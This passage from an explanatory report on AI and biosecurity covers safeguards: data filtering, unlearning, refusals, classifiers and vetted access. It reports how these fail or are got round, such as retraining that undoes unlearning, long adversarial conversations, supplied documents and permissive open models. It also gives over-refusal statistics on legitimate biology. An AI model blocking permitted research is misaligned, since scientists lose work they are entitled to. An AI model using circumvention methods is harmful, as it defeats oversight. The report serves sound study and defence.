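These scores have limits. No children took part, and the lawsuits mostly concern teenagers, who are older than the children KIDBench represents. The commercial models in the test were smaller, cheaper versions such as GPT-5-Mini and Claude Haiku 4.5, and the researchers tested models directly, without the parental controls of a finished product. The marking model came from DeepSeek, and another DeepSeek model scored highest when the questions gave no hint of a child, so the marker may have favoured a related model, but it was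 stricter on average than the six alternatives the researchers tried. Scores fell by as much as 0.96 points in simulated conversations of several turns.

### Allegations of help with violent attacks

The eight state suits also allege that ChatGPT helped users plan violent attacks, including mass shootings. This unproven allegation is the most direct claim that dangerous information from a chatbot has contributed to harm to others.

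Proof that an attacker had consulted a chatbot would not establish uplift, because the attacker may have asked for facts that a search would have returned in seconds, received a refusal, or ignored the answer. To estimate uplift, an investigator would have to identify a step that depended on the chatbot's answer and then determine whether the attacker could have completed it another way. A criminal case has no control group for testing the second point. A chatbot might also add to marginal risk without providing uplift, by making someone more willing to attack but no more capable of it.

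### Anthropic's disclosure about biological research

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) describes five cases in which scientists used its Claude models in ways that could support the development of biological weapons. The report is the company's account of its own service, and outsiders can't check the details because Anthropic withheld the names of the institutions, countries and specific biological agents. Anthropic chose the cases because they were notable rather than typical.

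The cases differ in how much the safeguards blocked and how much help the scientists got. In one, a classifier blocked a request for help with a funding application for research that could have made a virus more dangerous. Anthropic banned the accounts that made the request, but the operator of the platform involved returned within days. In another, a researcher exchanged thousands of messages with Claude over several weeks while planning experiments on a virus with pandemic potential. Classifiers had confined this work to older, weaker models, which Anthropic estimated gave limited uplift, mostly clerical help with data analysis and devising studies.

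A newer model, Claude Opus 5, did more in the third case, drafting a complete grant application, including the central hypothesis and experimental design, in about an hour. The classifiers allowed this because the stated aim was to weaken a virus, although the same knowledge could help someone strengthen one. The last two cases concerned venoms and toxins and had largely therapeutic aims, and the classifier hardly interfered. Anthropic says this was by design, since it had built the classifier to keep novices away from known weapons with potentially catastrophic effects.

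News coverage made the episode sound more clear-cut. In *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons*, Volz wrote for The New York Times that the company had disrupted “several potential plots” but could not tell whether the research was legitimate. The summary of CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI* said that Anthropic had blocked the scientists. But Anthropic does not assert that any of them intended harm, and it says it banned the users in the venom and toxin cases for breaking its rules on where people may use Claude. When it reviewed 30 days of activity linked to what it calls adversarial state institutions, it found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science.

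The laboratory trials tested only novices, but the disclosure is evidence that trained scientists want this help and will go to some trouble to get it. It is much weaker evidence of how much the scientists gained. Anthropic judged the uplift to be limited from the conversations in one case, with no comparison group. An hour is fast for a full grant application, but the scientists would still have had to make the experiment work, and they might have written a similar proposal without Claude. Anthropic also has a commercial and political interest in how readers see its safeguards, though some of its findings are unflattering, including the operator's quick return and the work that its classifiers let through.

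## Tests of safeguards: training data, refusals, classifiers and access

A novice who wants to start an outbreak might ask a chatbot how to make a dangerous virus. The developer may have kept the relevant papers out of the training data, trained the model to decline, or set a classifier to check the conversation. If the chatbot answers, the company may still notice the account, and a DNA supplier may refuse the novice's order.

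Weidinger and colleagues suggested in 2021 that knowing the origin of a risk can help developers find a remedy. For example, if a model leaks private data from its training set, the developer can redact that data. The researchers also thought that later measures, such as restricting who may use the model, could make the protection more robust. The same reasoning applies to dangerous information, although any measure that stops a malicious novice can also stop a student or a virologist.

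### Filtering the training data

For *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues removed text about hazardous biology from a body of training data, then trained models on the rest from scratch. A keyword search flagged documents with two or more suspicious terms, about 8 per cent of the main training set. A small classifier could then screen these documents and restore the harmless ones. Filtering took less than 1 per cent of the computing power used for training.

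On one version of a test of weapons-related biology, the filtered models did no better than chance, and the researchers found no loss of unrelated abilities. When they then tried to teach the models the missing material, the models were still substantially resistant after 10,000 training steps, whereas safeguards added after training had generally failed within a few hundred. The test covers facts related to biological weapons, so it doesn't measure whether anyone could make one.

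Anthropic's experiment had a smaller effect. In *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025) reduced a model's score on hazardous questions from 33.7 to 30.8 per cent, or about three fewer correct answers per hundred, with no significant loss on harmless tests. They describe this as a 33 per cent reduction because they count only the points above the 25 per cent expected from guessing, and those fell from 8.7 to 5.8.

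Choosing what to remove is difficult. The classifier that did best on AI-written test documents was too expensive to run on Anthropic's whole training set, and adding it as a second check made the filter worse. Chen and colleagues suspect this happened because real documents differ too much from the AI-written ones. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* also lists cost, filtering errors and damage to data quality as obstacles. Removing single words or word fragments instead of whole documents may help. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026), this method reduced unwanted abilities as much as document filtering did, with less harm to the abilities the researchers wanted to keep.

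Companies rarely disclose what they filter from training data. OpenAI says it removed hazardous biosecurity material from the training data of an open-weight model, according to Fortune's *Worried AI could teach people to build bioweapons* (2025). But Stella Biderman, who worked on *Deep Ignorance*, told the magazine that companies are "incredibly secretive" about such work.

The Chinese company Moonshot has applied the same idea to hacking. It cut hacking data before releasing the weights of its Kimi K3.1 Pro model and says it reduced the model's hacking skills, as Constantin (2026) reports in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*. The company also says the model rivals top American models on coding. Hacking may be harder to filter out than a specialised branch of virology because it draws on ordinary programming skills, which developers want their models to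 have.

### Unlearning, and why the knowledge can return

A developer can also try to remove knowledge from a finished model through unlearning, which usually means further training that makes the model do badly on a chosen subject. This is cheaper than training a new model, but the effect is often easy to reverse. In *Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers* (2026), a model treated with a standard unlearning method answered 26 per cent of hazardous biology questions correctly, about the same as guessing. After brief retraining, it answered 51 per cent correctly. A more robust version of the method resisted a similar attack better, with the treated model scoring 36 per cent, compared with 63 per cent for a model treated with the standard method.

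Filtering the training data may have a longer-lasting effect when combined with training that actively suppresses the unwanted knowledge. Glarou and Jaggi (2026) tested this combination in *DETER*. To catch up with an unfiltered model, theirs needed more than 20 times as much retraining text as a model that had only been through filtering. They used medical knowledge as a stand-in for dangerous knowledge, and their model was small, with one billion parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts).

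None of these methods stops a model from using a document that someone gives it. *RAG-Safety-Bench* (Indira Saravanan and Fraser, 2026) tested five open-weight models on harmful questions, with and without a Wikipedia article that contained the answer. With the article, the share of correct answers rose from 6 to 41 per cent for the Llama model and from 16 to 83 per cent for the Qwen model. Nobody had filtered the models' training data for the experiment, so the results show how retrieval affects ordinary safeguards.

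O'Brien and colleagues tested filtered models directly and found that they, too, could use hazardous information in a supplied passage. The researchers point out that a user who can find the passage may not need the model. This applies to a simple fact, but a user who finds a paper may still need the model's help to understand it. Another technique, which disrupts the model's internal processing of hazardous subjects, prevented the model from using the passage. No defence they tested withstood retraining combined with supplied text.

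### Refusals and safer answers

Refusal training changes the model's behaviour but leaves most of its knowledge in place. Developers show the model examples of requests it should decline, or reward it for declining them, and it learns to decline similar requests. The effect can fade over a long conversation. In *Evaluating Language Model Safety Across Long Adversarial Conversations*, Salmani and Lewis (2026) found that three open-weight models gave safe replies 85 to 100 per cent of the time at first but only 15 to 44 per cent after about 50 replies to a persistent simulated user.

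A refusal is also a crude response to a question with both harmless and harmful parts. OpenAI trains its models to give what it calls “safe completions”, which help as far as is safe and leave out the dangerous detail. A student who asks how a toxin affects the body might get an explanation of the illness and its treatment, but nothing about how to make the toxin.

Such answers are harder to test than refusals, because someone has to judge what information they still contain. Mahato (2026), in *Safeguard-Conditioned Uplift*, tried to automate this judgement with AI graders from three model families, but none of the graders met the standards he had set in advance. A warning at the top of an answer is therefore poor evidence that the rest is safe.

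A good reply to someone in crisis must also respond to their distress and direct them to help. In the tests with simulated children, models often declined but did too little else.

### Classifiers on requests and answers

A classifier, which the developer trains on labelled examples of harmful and harmless text, can catch what the model fails to refuse. Anthropic aims its “constitutional classifiers”, named after a written set of rules about what is harmful, at a narrow class of dangerous material. Because they run during every protected conversation, their size affects the running cost. In the filtering experiment, a small classifier did almost as well on test documents as one built on the much larger Claude 3.5 Sonnet, scoring 0.94 against 0.96 on a measure where 1 is perfect.

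Safeguards perform much less well on realistic research. *BioSecBench-Refusal* (Wintermute, Bhasin and colleagues, 2026) tested 16 combinations of a model and the software that runs it as an agent, using 61 routine tasks based on published biology and 46 fictional tasks that concealed a hazard. The combinations refused 7 to 74 per cent of the routine tasks and 1 to 62 per cent of the hazardous ones. Nearly all refused routine tasks more often than hazardous ones.

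Most of these refusals came from the companies' filters, before the model had processed the task. GPT-5.5's filter blocked 40 per cent of the routine tasks, while the model declined 4 per cent. Wintermute and colleagues conclude that the filters react to alarming vocabulary. Such vocabulary was common in the routine tasks, but the writers of the hazardous tasks had avoided it. This made the filters look worse in the comparison, though a careful attacker might avoid the same words.

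Models might do better if they examine the task first. When the researchers asked the agents to judge whether a task was dangerous, GPT-5.5 and Grok correctly refused 14.5 to 19.6 per cent of the hazardous tasks, compared with 13 per cent when they were only given the task. The gain is small and comes from a small sample, and most of the hazards still went undetected.

### Measuring over-refusal

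A model with a high refusal rate may be identifying dangerous requests or refusing biology questions regardless of risk. *RefusalBench* (Weidener, Brkić and colleagues, 2026) distinguished between these explanations using 47 sets of three matching questions about protein design. Each set posed the same task for proteins from a harmless, a borderline and a dual-use source. Across 19 models, refusal rates on these questions ranged from 0.1 to 94.6 per cent.

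The researchers then subtracted each model's refusal rate on harmless questions from its rate on dual-use ones. A model that refuses 95 per cent of both kinds of question therefore scores zero. Grok 4.20 had the best score, 0.787 out of 1, although it ranked seventh for refusals overall. Claude Opus 4.7's score was 65 per cent lower than those of earlier versions, and it was no better than they were at refusing dual-use requests.

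A model can do well on this score by refusing useful work on dangerous organisms, because the dual-use questions still described legitimate research. Some asked for proteins that bind to a toxin, which could be useful in a treatment. Weidener and colleagues also wrote 15 openly harmful requests. Eight models refused at least 95 per cent of the time, but three refused only once in 75 attempts. The researchers work for a company that develops AI for science, so they have an interest in models that answer biologists.

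To allow for legitimate research, *BioTIER* (Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues, 2026) sorts 542 questions into three tiers by who should get answers. General users should never get answers to the 249 most dangerous questions. Another 149, on sensitive research methods, should be open to verified scientists, and the remaining 144 should be open to everyone.

Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused 96.4 per cent of the questions in the two restricted tiers, the highest share among 52 models, but answered only 76.3 per cent of the open ones. Most models answered more than 98 per cent of the open questions, so over-refusal on this test was mainly a problem with Anthropic's most protected models. The harmless questions they refused were mostly about risky subjects.

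The trade-off between refusing restricted questions and answering open ones can change. When Marshall and colleagues retested Gemini 3.1 Pro in July 2026, its refusal rate on restricted questions had risen from 45.5 to 73.5 per cent since May, and it still answered nearly all the open ones. GPT-5.5's refusal rate fell from 67.2 to 52.3 per cent. A published refusal rate can evidently go out of date within weeks.

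Over-refusal may also push people towards models with weaker safeguards. In *Asking open models about molecular biology*, Constantinides and Quick (2026) asked several models about a method for preparing patient samples for genetic analysis. Claude Opus 5.5 refused on biosecurity grounds. Claude Opus 5 and four open-weight models answered, and Quick, a molecular biologist, graded the best open-weight answers above Opus 5's. This was a single question, but taking it to other models required very little effort. An attacker could do the same, and the most permissive model in BioTIER answered 95 per cent of the restricted questions by itself.

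### Measuring uplift with safeguards on

Several of the uplift trials removed safeguards to find out how much a model could help. The public usually uses models with safeguards on, which may make them less useful to attackers and to everyone else. But the safeguards may not make much difference, since 89.6 per cent of participants in the computer-based study by Zhang and colleagues reported little difficulty despite them. Mahato proposes measuring the whole system that a user interacts with and recording which part blocked each request.

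The arithmetic is simple. If the provider blocks a share P of legitimate requests, and an additional filter blocks a share D of those that remain, the total share blocked is:

P + (1 − P) × D

In Mahato's test, providers' safeguards blocked 33.1 per cent of legitimate biology questions to Claude Opus 4.8 and none to Gemini 3.5 or o4-mini. If a hospital using Claude Opus 4.8 added a filter that blocked a tenth of the remaining questions, the total blocked would rise to about 40 per cent. No added filter could bring the total below 33.1 per cent, because it would not receive the questions the provider had already blocked.

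Recording the source of each refusal also keeps researchers from crediting the wrong safeguard. In one of Mahato's experiments, two systems with added filters seemed good at telling risky questions from harmless ones, but all of this ability came from the provider's own safeguards. Mahato used sets of test questions rather than human participants. An uplift trial that gave one group the public version of a model, with its usual safeguards, would measure the effect on people directly.

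### Anthropic's precautionary decision

When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in 2025, it added protections meant to stop the model from helping with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. It had not established that the model would significantly help an attacker. It added the protections because its models had improved enough on its tests that it could no longer confidently rule out such help for people with a basic scientific education.

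The argument for this rule is that an unnecessary safeguard frustrates researchers, while a missing one could contribute to an epidemic, and the company might learn of its mistake only after an attack. But doubt alone gives no clear point at which to remove a safeguard. Ruling out uplift will probably get harder as models improve, and researchers will keep running into refusals even if the danger turns out to be small.

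Anthropic limited that cost by applying the protections only to the models that raised the concern. BioTIER's results fit this policy. Most of the Claude Opus and Sonnet models it tested refused more than 90 per cent of the restricted questions, but the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 refused only 41.1 per cent.

### Vetted access and account monitoring

A company can also let verified researchers use a less restricted model, as BioTIER's middle tier assumes. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that developers could instead filter hazardous material out of the training data and put it in a database that the model can search only when it is serving trusted users. This would take advantage of a filtered model's ability to use documents it is given, which is a weakness of filtering in other settings.

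Vetting can establish who someone is and where they work, but it is a poor test of their intentions. The scientists in Anthropic's September 2026 disclosure might well have passed a check of their qualifications. Independent researchers and people at little-known institutions might fail one despite having good reasons to ask.

Anthropic's staff monitor use of its models for signs of misuse, and a pattern over many conversations may reveal more than any single message. The company can then ban the account, though one banned operator in the September disclosure returned within days. Monitoring also means that a company examines the conversations of people who have done nothing wrong.

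### Screening DNA orders

A novice who gets useful instructions may still need to buy DNA. Many suppliers compare each order with a list of dangerous sequences, which can stop a buyer regardless of which AI model they used. ScholarPeer's *No Single Safeguard Stops AI-Aided Bioweapons, Analysts Argue* (2026) reports that researchers used protein-design software to produce variants that the screening tools did not reliably catch, and that they later patched the gap.

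A RAND report from August 2026 proposes nine overlapping defences. Its analysts think that cutting off information and materials may stop a lone attacker, but that governments will mostly have to deter state programmes in other ways. They also recommend that AI companies, DNA suppliers and government agencies pool their warning signs, because a strange chatbot conversation and a strange DNA order may each look harmless to the company that sees it.

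### The censorship objection

In 2021, Weidinger and colleagues listed illegitimate censorship among the malicious uses of language models and warned that reducing one risk can aggravate another. Safeguards against dangerous information could make censorship easier, because a system that recognises and blocks questions about viruses could, with different rules, block questions about a protest. Even if their intentions were good, a few companies would be deciding what millions of people may learn.

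The best reply is to keep the rules narrow and tiered. Marshall and colleagues argue that only a tiny fraction of biological knowledge could contribute to a catastrophe, and their scheme lets anyone ask general and educational questions. Narrow rules also make wrongful blocks easier to challenge, because the user can point to the limit the company overstepped.

Current systems don't always keep to such limits. Marshall and colleagues found that Anthropic's models were more likely than other companies' to refuse conceptual questions as well as practical ones. Publishing exactly what a model will refuse could help an attacker, so some secrecy is reasonable, but the public then has to trust the company's judgement. Independent auditors could check that judgement if they had confidential access to the rules and a sample of blocked requests.

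### What survives when the weights are public

Many of these safeguards depend on the developer running the model. EleutherAI, the research group that co-led the filtering study, argues in its blog post *Deep Ignorance* that refusal training and input filters can plausibly work only when users reach the model through a service that the developer monitors. Once people have downloaded the weights (the trained parameters), the developer can't recall the copies or monitor their use.

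| Safeguard | After the weights are public |
|---|---|
| Filtering before training | Stays in the model and is costly to reverse, but users can supply the missing text |
| Unlearning and refusal training | Stay in the model at first, but retraining can undo them |
| Classifiers, monitoring and vetted access | Work only on services whose operators choose to use them |
| DNA-order screening | Works as before |

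Filtering is therefore especially valuable for open-weight models, and the developer has to do it before release. The other measures may achieve little. In tests published by the US standards agency NIST, for example, British and American government bodies found that the safeguards on Moonshot's earlier open-weight model, Kimi K3, did not prevent it from attempting offensive hacking tasks.

OpenAI's GPT-oss 120B refused more often than any other open-weight model tested in BioTIER, declining 47.1 per cent of the restricted questions. Marshall and colleagues tested it without retraining, so someone who altered it might get more answers. But they also counted substantive wrong answers as failures to refuse, and a model with filtered training data may give many of those. Its refusal rate is therefore a poor guide to how much dangerous information it can provide.
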